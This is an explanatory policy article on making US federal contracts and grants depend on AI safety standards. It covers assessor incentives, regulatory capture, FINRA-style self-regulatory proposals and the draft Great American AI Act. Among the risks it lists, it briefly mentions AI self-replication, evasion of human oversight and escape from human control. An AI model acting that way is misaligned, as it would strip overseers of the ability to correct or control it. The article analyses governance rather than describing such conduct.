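# Tying public funding and procurement eligibility to AI safety standards

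## How a spending condition gives a private standard force

A spending condition is a rule that only those who meet a stated requirement may receive a public contract, grant or payment. US students, for example, can use federal aid only at colleges that a recognised private accreditor has approved. Several proposals would extend this arrangement to artificial intelligence (AI), requiring companies to meet a safety standard before they sell AI systems to government or receive public research money. The standard might require a company to test its models for dangerous capabilities before release, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Federal agencies already write clauses about AI into their contracts, so the legal means to impose such a condition exist.

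Bidding for public contracts is voluntary, so a company that dislikes the standard can refuse it and lose only the public money. This makes a spending condition milder than a licence and easier for a government to adopt. A private body with no legal powers can write the standard, because the force comes from requiring companies to meet it to get the money. It is uncertain how strong that force is. The useful measure is leverage, meaning how much the condition changes what a developer would otherwise have done.

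### The chain of roles

Accounts of regulation typically have two parties, a regulator and a target. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017), in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, added a third, the intermediary, which may supply expertise, monitor the target or build trust in it. Abbott and colleagues, in *Enriching the RIT framework*, extended the model to longer chains of actors and stressed how much depends on who selects the intermediary.

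A spending condition based on a private standard involves five roles. The funder holds the money, and the developer builds the AI system and wants the money. The standard-setter writes the requirement, and the assessor judges whether the developer meets it. The overseer, usually a public body, approves and monitors assessors and can remove them.

An imaginary developer, Larkfield, hopes to sell a system for sorting disability claims to a federal benefits agency, which is the funder. In its solicitation (the document that invites bids), the agency requires bidders to hold a current certificate of compliance with a named AI safety standard. An association of engineers, companies and academics wrote that standard by committee two years earlier. Larkfield finds that its incident reporting and security fall short, and spends money on both. It then picks a testing firm from a public office's list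 of approved assessors and pays the firm's fee. The firm inspects Larkfield's records, tests the model and issues the certificate. Larkfield bids, wins and promises in the contract to keep complying with the standard. A year later, the public office may audit the testing firm's file or a former employee may complain, and either could lead the agency to end the contract.

The agency never examined the model. It relied on a certificate from a firm that Larkfield had hired. This arrangement is common in US regulatory programmes that use private assessors in place of government inspectors. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, observed in *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012) that the assessed companies generally hire and pay their assessors. ACUS therefore gave much of the responsibility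 to the overseer, which might audit a number of assessments each year, test products off the shelf, take complaints from the public and suspend or expel bad assessors. Where the risks are high, it wanted stricter rules on independence, such as a duty to disclose conflicts of interest or to change assessor after a fixed number of assessments.

### Contracts, grants and market access

Contracts are the most direct way to give a private standard force. In Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, Congress required federal agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. The rule binds only the agencies, but *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) describes how it also affected the wider market. Vendors had to document that their products conformed, other large buyers began to ask for the same documents, and vendors found it cheaper to build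 one accessible product than to maintain a separate federal version.

A grant can carry a condition that covers much more than the funded project. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, has had guidelines for nearly fifty years on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA molecules together. The current version (NIH, 2024) requires any institution that takes NIH money for recombinant DNA research to apply the guidelines to all such research, "irrespective of the source of funding". A university that breaks the rules in a privately funded project can therefore lose its NIH funds for other recombinant research. NIH may suspend, limit or end the funds, or it may impose the lighter sanction of requiring the institution to get its approval before starting projects.

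Under the grants policy in NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, each institution sets up its own biosafety committee to review experiments and must post the minutes of meetings held since June 2025 on a public website. NIH writes the standard itself, so the example shows how funding gives a standard force, not how a private standard-setter works. In August, NIH (2026) proposed a replacement that would keep the funding condition and widen its scope from recombinant and synthetic molecules to biohazards in general. If an AI funding rule copied the NIH design, a developer that took one public grant would have to apply the standard to every model it builds.

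A market-access condition bars a product from sale to any buyer unless it meets a stated requirement. For example, in a 2008 product safety act, Congress made a standard from the private body ASTM mandatory for all toys sold in the United States, as ASTM's *Safer Children's Toys* announced at the time. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees compliance, and every children's product must pass tests at a laboratory the commission has accepted. CPSC's *Third Party Testing* puts the number of such laboratories at more than 600. A toymaker that refuses to comply loses all its American customers, whereas an AI developer that refuses a federal contract condition can still sell commercially, which is a real alternative for a company with large private sales.

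### Floors and discriminators

A buyer can use the standard in a competition as what Tillipman calls a floor or a discriminator. If the standard is a floor, a bid cannot win without the certificate, whereas a discriminator only improves the bidder's score.

A certificate's value to a bidder depends on whether it is a floor or a discriminator. Suppose a contract would bring Larkfield $400 million in profit. As a floor, the certificate raises Larkfield's chance of winning from zero to, say, 50%, so its expected value is $200 million. As a discriminator, it might raise the chance from 40% to 50%, which is worth $40 million. If compliance costs $50 million, Larkfield will pay for it only if the certificate is a floor.

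Tillipman still argues that the discriminator is often more powerful at first, because it changes behaviour before anyone announces a mandate. Her argument can hold if Larkfield's rivals get certified, since Larkfield's chance of winning without a certificate may then drop to 10%, making the certificate worth $160 million. Discriminators should work best where several close competitors bid, and badly where the agency has only one plausible supplier.

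A private standard can become a minimum requirement for government contracts in three ways. Congress may write it into law, or the president may order it and leave officials to write the purchasing rules. A single agency can also put it in a solicitation, which needs no general rule and attracts the least notice. Government contractors can then demand the same of their own suppliers, so a model developer may face the government's terms without having signed a government contract.

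### Why governments delegate, and how the idea reached AI policy

In *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2016), the White House Office of Management and Budget tells US agencies to use standards from private consensus bodies in both purchasing and regulation, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that substitutes its own standard must report why. The stated goals include saving the government the cost of writing standards and drawing on private expertise. In return, the private body must run an open process with a right of appeal and a balance of interests, so that no single interest dominates.

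The reasoning for using private assessors is similar. ACUS noted that agencies have more products and companies to check each year, but their staff has not grown to match. Private assessors bring money and skill, and they can work abroad.

In AI policy, interest in purchasing came first, and its early advocates focused on the systems that governments themselves use. Mulligan and Bamberger, in *Procurement As Policy* (2019), warned that agencies which buy machine-learning systems as if they were ordinary goods leave policy choices to the vendor's designers. Doty and Sarkesian, in *To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool* (2021), saw purchasing as a way to influence the industry. The federal government spent over $20.7 billion on information technology, software and related engineering in fiscal year 2019, and some of the biggest technology companies held such contracts. Doty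 and Sarkesian suggested that stricter terms might lead the largest suppliers to adopt better practices. Their concerns were bias, transparency and accountability.

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, written while the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal, O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung applied the idea of private standards to the risk of catastrophic failures in advanced AI. They wrote that in the United States, informal networks of experts often settle on good practice, a private body turns some of it into a standard, and lawmakers then cite the standard in a statute or regulation. They expected AI safety rules to arrive the same way and worried that no suitable standard would be ready in time. Standards bodies can revise a standard faster than a legislature or agency can revise a rule, though they conceded that these bodies are slow too. Their other reservations were that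 industry employees fill many of the seats, that the public has little say and that a copy of a standard often costs hundreds of dollars.

They credited much of the argument to a 2019 report by Cihon. In a reply to the post, Cihon added the doubt that standards are good at spreading practices from the leading companies to everyone else but have difficulty influencing the leaders. This is a problem for AI safety because much of the worry concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

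In *AI Governance through Markets* (2025), Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin described procurement, along with insurance, auditing and investors' due diligence, as a way to make unsafe practice expensive. They did not claim that market forces alone would protect the public.

### A model of the supplier's choice

A supplier that faces a floor can stay out, comply in earnest, or comply on paper, which means obtaining the certificate without making the changes. Let V be the expected profit from eligibility, c the cost of real compliance, F the penalty for false compliance, and p the chance that someone finds the shortfall and the government punishes it. Assume that paper compliance costs nothing and that a supplier that is caught and punished loses V and pays F.

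Staying out yields nothing. Real compliance yields V − c. Paper compliance yields V with probability 1 − p and a loss of F with probability p, which averages (1 − p)V − pF. Real compliance therefore beats staying out if

V > c

and beats paper compliance if V − c > (1 − p)V − pF, which simplifies to

p(V + F) > c.

Let V be $200 million, c be $50 million and F be $100 million. The first inequality holds comfortably. The second requires p to exceed 50/300, or one in six.

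| Chance of detection and punishment (p) | Real compliance | Paper compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $150m | $197m |
| 5% | $150m | $185m |
| One in six | $150m | $150m |
| 30% | $150m | $110m |

At p = 1%, paper compliance is $47 million more profitable than real compliance. To reverse that with penalties alone, the government would have to raise F above $4.8 billion. Doubling V to $400 million also does little, lowering the threshold for p only from one in six to one in ten. A large contract with weak checking attracts many suppliers but gives them little reason to change.

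A small contract does not satisfy the first inequality. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) analysed more than 600 state AI contracts and found a median value of about $1 million. No developer would spend $50 million to qualify for a contract of that size. Even if the whole contract price were profit, more than fifty such buyers would have to adopt the same standard to justify the expense.

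The model leaves out several factors that change the threshold. Paper compliance usually costs money, because the supplier has to write the documents and pay the assessor. If it costs $20 million, the threshold drops to 10%. A company that is exposed can also lose private customers. A $700 million loss of this kind would lower the threshold to 5%, but it only arises if the findings become public. Assessors also wrongly fail some honest suppliers. If one in ten loses eligibility this way, real compliance is worth $130 million instead of $150 million, and the threshold rises to about 23%.

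Companies also differ in how averse they are to risk. Moreira Tomei and colleagues value a risky investment as its average return minus λσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the returns and λ is the company's aversion to risk. Paper compliance at p = 1% has a standard deviation of about $30 million, so at that level of checking only a company with λ above roughly 1.6 would comply in earnest.

For AI, the most important omission concerns firms that would comply anyway. For these firms, c should count only the additional cost of meeting the standard. A developer that already does $40 million of the required $50 million of work needs to do only $10 million more, so a 3.3% chance of punishment is enough to make it comply. But the condition has added only that $10 million of work. All the suppliers in a scheme can therefore comply even if the condition has had almost no effect on what they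 do.

### How a condition loses its force

The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), defined regulatory capture as the process by which "special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". Where public and private bodies share the work, a standard-setter, assessor or overseer is captured when it comes to favour the interests of those it judges. *Law Proofing the Future* describes AI as especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, the companies know far more than the officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats capture as an argument against a central government regulator, and adds that it need not involve corruption. Private bodies can also be captured, since a committee on frontier AI will need people who understand frontier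 models, and most of them work for the developers.

A captured standard-setter lowers c. Suppose its committee deletes the expensive requirements, so compliance costs $2 million. Real compliance is then a better choice for suppliers than paper compliance, even at p = 1%. Every supplier meets the standard honestly and the inspection record looks excellent, but the way anyone builds AI has changed very little.

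Assessor shopping lowers p because a supplier that may choose among several approved assessors can pick the most lenient, however strict the others are. If three assessors would expose a shortfall with probabilities of 30%, 20% and 5%, their average of about 18% is above the one-in-six threshold, but a supplier that wants to cheat will hire the third. An overseer will do more to counter this by setting a minimum for every assessor than by raising the average.

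Lax enforcement lowers p even when assessors find shortfalls, because p is the chance of discovery multiplied by the chance of punishment after discovery. If an assessor finds 40% of shortfalls and the government acts on one in twenty of those, p is 2%. Officials may hesitate because they depend on the supplier, or because total exclusion seems too harsh for the fault. The NIH option of requiring prior approval is one answer to the second problem, since it is a milder penalty than withdrawing funds and officials can use it more readily.

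### Five questions for any such scheme

The same few facts decide how well a scheme of this kind works, whether it covers AI developers, hospitals or toys.

1. **What is eligibility worth?** The answer should be in profit, set against the cost of compliance and the supplier's other business.
2. **Who writes the standard?** The makeup of the committee, and whether the public can read the text, give some indication of whether the requirements will stay demanding.
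3. **Who picks and pays the assessor?** A supplier that does both can shop for leniency unless the overseer prevents it.
4. **How often do shortfalls cost a supplier its eligibility?** A low number is ambiguous, since it can come from good conduct or from poor detection. Independent tests of the same suppliers help to tell the two apart.
5. **Did the outcome that the standard was meant for improve?** The model has no term for this. Suppliers can comply fully with a standard that does nothing to reduce accidents, infections or security breaches, and only data on those harms, ideally with a comparison group outside the scheme, can reveal it.

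## Proposals to open federal contracts only to approved AI developers

In June 2026, President Trump asked AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Companies can refuse. That spring and summer, advocates, executives and members of Congress proposed plans that would give developers a stronger reason to accept outside review. The plans differ in who would write the safety standard and what a developer would gain by meeting it. Two rely on federal contracts, and the others on access to the US market, protection from lawsuits, or fines.

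### Contracts that depend on a government review

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposed the simplest arrangement in a letter to the president on 11 May. A developer could hold federal contracts only if it had its models evaluated before release and received a "greenlight". The methods would come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models by agreement with developers.

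The rule would cover any developer that had spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past 12 months, and any frontier developer that earned at least $500 million a year from AI products and services. Affiliated companies would count as one, so a developer could not avoid the rule by splitting itself up. The group preferred a threshold for companies to one for models because much of a system's ability now comes from the software around the model and from computing power. A threshold based only on the model would soon be out of date. The group also wanted to spare small firms.

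The review would begin with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The group also listed risks that might be added, including self-replication and evasion of human oversight.

Under this plan the government writes the standard and judges compliance, so there is no private committee for developers to capture. A more likely abuse is that officials would use the review against a company they are in a dispute with. The group therefore asked that reviewers recuse themselves when their agency is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer, and that the Government Accountability Office be able to examine the program. It gave CAISI at least an advisory role but did not name the office that would grant approval.

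A developer with little government business could skip the review. Perhaps for this reason, the group paired the contract rule with mandatory reporting under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It also asked Congress to create an enforcement office that could impose civil penalties.

### An industry body that writes the standard

In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) proposes that the developers write the standard through a self-regulatory organisation (SRO). An SRO is a private industry body that writes and enforces binding rules for its members under a public agency's supervision. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

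Thomas argued that a full SRO needs a statute, because only Congress can make membership compulsory and the rules binding. In the meantime, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, which would exempt them from antitrust liability while they worked together on safety. The developers' body would draft testing guidelines, CAISI would approve them, and federal agencies would require suppliers to comply. Developers that joined early would help set norms that Congress might later write into law.

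Once Congress acted, every US developer with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (the individual calculations of a training run) would have to join. Part of CAISI would become the supervisor and control that threshold. Thomas kept this power from the members because established companies would have an interest in setting the threshold to suit themselves.

Thomas considered the SRO's board perhaps the most important choice. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and member companies would elect the industry governors instead of holding one seat each. A new independent governor would need majority support from both groups, and the supervisor could veto the choice. Only the board could remove its members, who would serve for more than four years. Since the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, Thomas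 saw the board as the best available protection against political interference.

Without outside pressure, an SRO would have reason to stop after writing one adequate set of rules. Thomas's remedy combines powers from two existing regulators. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the electricity grid's standards body to propose a standard on a given matter, and the SEC can rewrite the rules of the SROs it supervises. The AI supervisor could set a deadline for a rule and impose its own if the SRO's response was inadequate.

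Staff who had no part in designing the tests would audit developers' work, from data selection to monitoring after release. Models would have to pass safety evaluations even if the developer used them only internally. The SRO would settle most disputes and impose lighter sanctions, such as extra testing, while the supervisor could suspend a model or impose large fines. A developer could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor and then to a federal court.

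The money would come from a charge on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost to their customers. Thomas expected this to dilute any single developer's influence over the budget. He also wanted the SRO to pay engineers about $1 million a year, which he thought Congress would never allow for civil servants.

Most of these safeguards depend on the statute. Without it, nobody can compel cloud companies to pay the charge, so the interim body would presumably depend on its members' contributions. Thomas also expected the statute to name the first independent governors or create a committee to choose them. The SRO would therefore be least protected against capture while federal contracts were the reward for membership, and its early members would be setting norms that he expected to last. CAISI's approval would be the main check during that period.

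### Approval as a condition of US release

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body modelled on FINRA. Google had published a similar plan, called "FARO", in June. Under Hassabis's plan, as Kahn (2026) describes it in *A FINRA for AI?*, the leading developers would fund the body, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. The body would test frontier models and work with government agencies and laboratories on national security. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, about 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, the government could make them compulsory for any model a company wanted to distribute in the United States.

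The plan's eventual reward is access to the whole US market, which is worth far more to a frontier developer than federal contracts. During the voluntary stage, however, a developer gains little beyond reputation. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio objected that the plan needs to specify precisely how it would move from the voluntary stage to the compulsory one, and to require independent audits of compliance.

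A release condition also has to deal with foreign developers that never seek approval. Google and Hassabis agreed that the rules must cover foreign models. Thomas would forbid cloud companies to offer a foreign model until the SRO had certified the US version. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, he proposed a public register of tested versions, the only ones businesses could deploy. He accepted that determined individuals would still evade the rules, but expected the rules to cover most business use.

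Microsoft's leaders endorsed Hassabis's idea, as Kahn reported, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reported that the administration was considering an independent body to vet models with industry input. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, which would have the SEC oversee the body. Thomas doubted that choice because the SEC knows SROs well but lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge cyber or biological threats.

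### Licensed auditors in the Great American AI Act

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a bipartisan discussion draft dated 2 June, would have CAISI license private auditors of frontier developers, called independent verification organisations (IVOs). Section 112 covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

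To get a licence, an applicant would give CAISI a plan of the benchmarks and methods it intends to use. CAISI's director would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. The IVOs would therefore propose much of the detailed standard themselves. They would have to verify an "acceptable" level of risk mitigation, which the draft defines as enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as weapons assistance or loss of control. Under this test, a developer that expects enormous benefits from its model could use them to justify a great deal of danger.

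Each covered developer would have to hire an IVO within a year of enactment and undergo an audit every six months. The IVO would see unredacted records and report to CAISI. If new information overturned an earlier finding, the IVO would have seven days to report the change. CAISI could order further audits to check an IVO's results, and would have to revoke the IVO's licence if it lost its independence or if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected.

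These powers help prevent assessor shopping, but the developer would still choose its IVO, and section 112 does not require it to change auditor after a number of years. The draft also gives licensed IVOs immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they have audited, so a careless IVO would risk very little beyond losing its licence. The only exception is for death or serious injury that a plaintiff can prove, by clear and convincing evidence, resulted from wilful misconduct.

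The penalties fall mainly on developers that avoid or obstruct the audit. A developer that fails to hire an IVO, refuses access, omits its report, keeps no records or misrepresents the findings could pay up to $1 million a day. The maximum over a year is $365 million, almost three-quarters of annual revenue for a developer at the threshold but less than 4% for one with revenue of $10 billion.

The penalty clause does not cover bad audit results. Under section 111, a developer could face the same fine for breaking its own published safety framework, but not for following a weak one. CAISI would have to specify in its rules when corrective action is mandatory, and the attorney general could ask a court to order compliance. But unless regulators or a court intervened, a developer could still release the model after an unfavourable report.

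Neither section involves federal contracts. Developers would instead benefit from section 121, which would stop states from regulating the development of AI models. All three sections would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. The first audits would be due at the end of the first year, leaving time for about four rounds before the sections expire.

CAISI would be the overseer, with an authorised budget of $100 million a year. The draft caps staff pay at the vice-president's salary, well below the $1 million that Thomas thought AI engineers cost. Leadership turnover is also a problem for every plan that relies on CAISI. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and Kahn noted a belief that the office had lost influence in disputes within the administration.

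### Schemes that offer permission or protection from lawsuits

Earlier proposals also relied on private assessors and offered rewards that are easy to confuse with procurement. Thomas's April 2026 article, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, compares several of these proposals with a self-regulatory organization (SRO).

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets", in which government would license competing private regulators and developers would have to hire one. In the version Thomas described, a government expert group sets mandatory standards and licenses auditors, and a developer needs an auditor's approval to deploy and sell a model. Thomas objected that the expert group could not tell whether an auditor's results were valid without running its own tests, so it would end up repeating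 the auditors' work.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, designed a voluntary scheme in which government certifies private governing bodies and developers who join one receive protection from lawsuits. If one member's safety failure leads the government to decertify the body, all its members lose that protection, so each has a reason to choose a strict body and watch the others. Thomas pointed out that this peer pressure is weak in a body with few members. The nonprofit organisation Fathom supported a similar idea in California's bill SB-813. Under the bill, a state commission would license IVOs, and developers verified by an IVO would gain liability benefits. The federal draft also calls its auditors IVOs, but it gives the liability protection to the auditors rather than the developers.

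Liability protection is an awkward reward for safety because it is worth most to the developers most likely to cause harm. It also removes a deterrent for developers that earn the certificate. Thomas thought this deterrent was already weak, since a catastrophe could leave a developer owing more in damages than it could pay. If he is right, the public gives up little in the worst cases by granting the protection, but those cases also give developers little reason to seek it.

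| Scheme | Who writes the standard | Who assesses | What the developer gains or loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government greenlight | CAISI | Government reviewers | Federal contracts |
| Industry SRO before legislation | The SRO, with CAISI's approval | Unsettled | Federal contracts |
| Industry SRO after legislation | The SRO, with the supervisor's approval | SRO staff | Permission to deploy |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body | The body, with government laboratories | Little at first, later US release |
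| Great American AI Act draft | IVOs propose methods and CAISI approves them | An IVO that the developer hires | Fines for avoiding the audit |
| Regulatory markets | A government expert group | Licensed private auditors | Permission to deploy |
| Ball's private governance | Competing private bodies | The same bodies | Protection from lawsuits |
| SB-813 | A state commission | Licensed IVOs | Liability benefits |

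### FINRA's powers and record

Any firm that deals in securities for customers in the United States must join FINRA, and more than 3,000 belong. FINRA writes rules on their conduct, inspects them, and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's. Minor rule changes take effect on publication, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger revisions need public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months. Thomas sees this two-speed procedure as the best way to keep up with AI, since an SRO could update a test benchmark at once.

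The record is mixed. In the 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their margins wide. The SEC concluded in 1996 that FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), had failed to oversee the market properly and that dealers had undue influence over its regulatory work. The SEC ordered 14 changes, including more public representation in NASD's governance. Bernie Madoff also ran an enormous fraud from inside the industry, and FINRA responded by creating a whistleblower office.

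More recent complaints are that FINRA is too lenient. According to Kahn, former FINRA enforcement chief Brad Bennett said that fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay one periodically than to comply. FINRA also has the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". It labeled none in the first year, but SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has some interest in the result, but its count came from public records.

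Bennett's complaint fits the model of a supplier's choice. A company that keeps its market access after being caught loses only the fine, so honest compliance pays only if

pF > c,

in which V, the value of access, no longer appears. With compliance at $50 million and a 30% chance of punishment, the fine would have to exceed $167 million. Compulsory membership gives FINRA the power to exclude, but this adds little deterrence against large firms if they do not expect FINRA to use it.

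Critics also say FINRA has a conflict of interest because it spends the fines it collects. FINRA (2026) responds that it accounts for fine money separately from its operating budget and restricts its use. In favour of the SRO model, Thomas cited the SEC's repeated conclusion that its expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh its weaknesses. However, the SEC helps run the system it was judging, and neither its conclusion nor the critics' examples show how brokers would have behaved under a public regulator.

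### The constitutional limit on private power

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, US law allows private bodies to help regulate only if they remain subordinate to public officials. The doctrine matters most where a private body can shut a company out of its line of business.

The leading recent case is *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*. FINRA tried to expel Alpine, a brokerage, through an expedited process. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC concluded that FINRA probably could not do so before the SEC had reviewed the merits. The court was considering a preliminary injunction, so it judged only Alpine's likelihood of success and did not issue a final ruling. The decision concerned expulsion and did not bar FINRA from writing rules or inspecting firms.

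Frazier (2026) argues in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* that the case matters for AI because a developer that needs approval from a self-regulatory organization (SRO) to release a model could lose billions of dollars if refused, and courts would expect a public agency to control a decision with such high stakes. Closer supervision would solve the legal problem, but it would bring back the approvals, appeals and delays that an SRO was meant to avoid.

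Frazier found the same drift in the history of securities regulation. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted the exchanges to lead while government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". After gaps emerged in the exchanges' work, Congress put more of their rules and disciplinary actions under SEC review in 1975. The private bodies survived, but the federal government gradually took control of more of their work.

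Frazier accepted that an AI body's technical standards could change continuously and that routine audits could follow fixed procedures. The delay would come mainly from the fuller review that would apply when the body wanted to block a release or impose another heavy sanction. Developers care most about speed at that point, because a model held up for months by an appeal may be out of date when it reaches the market. Frazier suggested that Congress set deadlines for the review and decide in advance whether a developer may release the model with temporary safeguards during an appeal.

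Frazier would also split the work among several private evaluation bodies, each overseen by an agency with expertise in its field. The body for cyber risks, for example, might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set minimum standards for all of them, and a public agency would either make any decision to block a model or review it before it took effect. Frazier conceded that developers might look for the most lenient body, lowering standards. The same concern applies to competition among college accreditors.

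*One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan 2026) went further. Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which argued in a recent court brief that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. On this view, people who enforce federal law must be appointed under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, usually with Senate confirmation, FINRA's staff are not, and public review of FINRA's decisions would not fix that. No court has to accept this advocate's argument, but an AI SRO would face the same challenge.

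A contract condition is legally safer. Frazier distinguished bodies that publish voluntary testing methods from bodies that compel evidence, impose fines or block deployment, and Thomas's interim SRO would be much closer to the first kind. CAISI would approve the SRO's guidelines, and a federal agency would decide whom to hire. A developer that refused the condition could still sell to everyone else, which makes the condition easier to defend in law but also limits its leverage.

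### Capture, and the designs meant to prevent it

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, written for the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, Steele (2026) accepted a self-regulatory organization as one part of AI regulation but not as a substitute for public rules. He worried about locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

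The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* focuses on money, comparing an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. FINRA addresses this conflict of interest by seating more public governors than industry ones, but the paper notes a concern that the public governors' own interests may shift over time and lead the board away from public priorities. It also says that a body with early access to every frontier model would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies, a problem FINRA has never had.

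One proposed remedy is to separate three jobs. Only funders outside the industry would pay to define what "safe" and "tested" mean, developers would pay for shared testing tools, and evaluation would be a separate function. This should reduce the sponsors' influence over the standard, but someone would still have to find neutral funding and recruit experts who do not work for the developers.

Thomas relied on the board, the funding and rivalry between members. His charge on computing power would spread the cost widely, but Google and some other large providers of computing also develop or invest in frontier models. His rules would also require a candidate for independent governor to win majority support from the industry governors, who could block anyone they expected to be a harsh critic. Thomas wanted this approval so that companies would respect the independent governors, and he gave those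 governors the same power to reject candidates.

He also argued that developers want their rivals scrutinised, and that some company will always gain from enforcement of a rule that costs its competitors more. This rivalry should support enforcement of a security rule that one developer already meets and another does not, but it offers no protection if a committee deletes a requirement that all the members find expensive. Thomas expected an AI SRO to have perhaps a dozen members, which would make it fairly easy for them to agree to such a deletion. He thought the small number would also make them easier to watch.

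FINRA is trying to give up the public majority that most of these designs depend on. Thomas counted 12 public governors and 10 from industry on the current board. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reported that on 2 November FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two. A board of 13, the smallest allowed, would have seven industry governors, five public ones and the chief executive.

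FINRA argued that circumstances have changed since 1996, particularly because NASD's sale of Nasdaq in 2006 ended one source of conflict. It would keep a public majority on its audit committee, and professional staff would still control enforcement decisions. The SEC published the request on 10 November. Whatever the SEC decides, a public majority that a regulator created after a scandal can come under pressure years later. A public majority for an AI body would be more secure in a statute than in the body's own rules.

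Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, would require less of private standards. They favoured voluntary standards that companies, academics and civil society groups develop together in an open process. They admitted that industry can capture that process, but thought careful design and government support could keep the problem manageable. They thought voluntary standards should be compared with regulation as governments actually practise it, since every real institution falls short of an ideal one. Voluntary standards also let several approaches compete before one becomes compulsory.

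Mueller and Yoo's examples of successful private standards include the internet, mobile networks and encryption. A company has its own reason to follow an internet standard, because otherwise its product can't connect to anyone else's. A test for dangerous capabilities gives a developer no comparable benefit and may delay a model's release. Anthropic, quoted in Thomas's April article, said it dropped a safety guarantee because unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mueller and Yoo's comparison is a good reason not to reject private standards for being imperfect, but it doesn't explain why developers would adopt an expensive one. A federal contract condition could give them part of the reason while still letting them decline.

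### Where the plans stood at the end of 2026

The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported in late August that the White House plan had stalled after officials circulated a draft order for an AI SRO. On 29 September the administration announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026), published shortly before the text came out, said the pact raised questions about enforcement.

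An order or an accord cannot make membership compulsory, which Thomas considered essential, and by the start of December Congress had passed no law to create an AI SRO. The Great American AI Act, drafted by Obernolte and Trahan, lapses if it has not passed when the congressional term ends on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. A condition on federal contracts does not have to wait for Congress, because the president can order agencies to change what they require of suppliers.

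## What US federal contracts require of AI suppliers

As of late 2026, most of the conditions that federal agencies attach to the AI they buy protect government data or aim to keep a model's answers accurate and politically neutral. Officials wrote these conditions, and the buying agency judges whether a supplier complies, largely from the supplier's own documents. None of the conditions makes a contract depend on whether a model could help someone build a weapon or could escape human control.

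### The White House memos on buying AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, and its director, Russell Vought, has issued two memos on buying AI. The general one, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025. It excludes national security systems, the intelligence agencies, most purchases for research, and common products, such as word processors, in which AI plays a small part.

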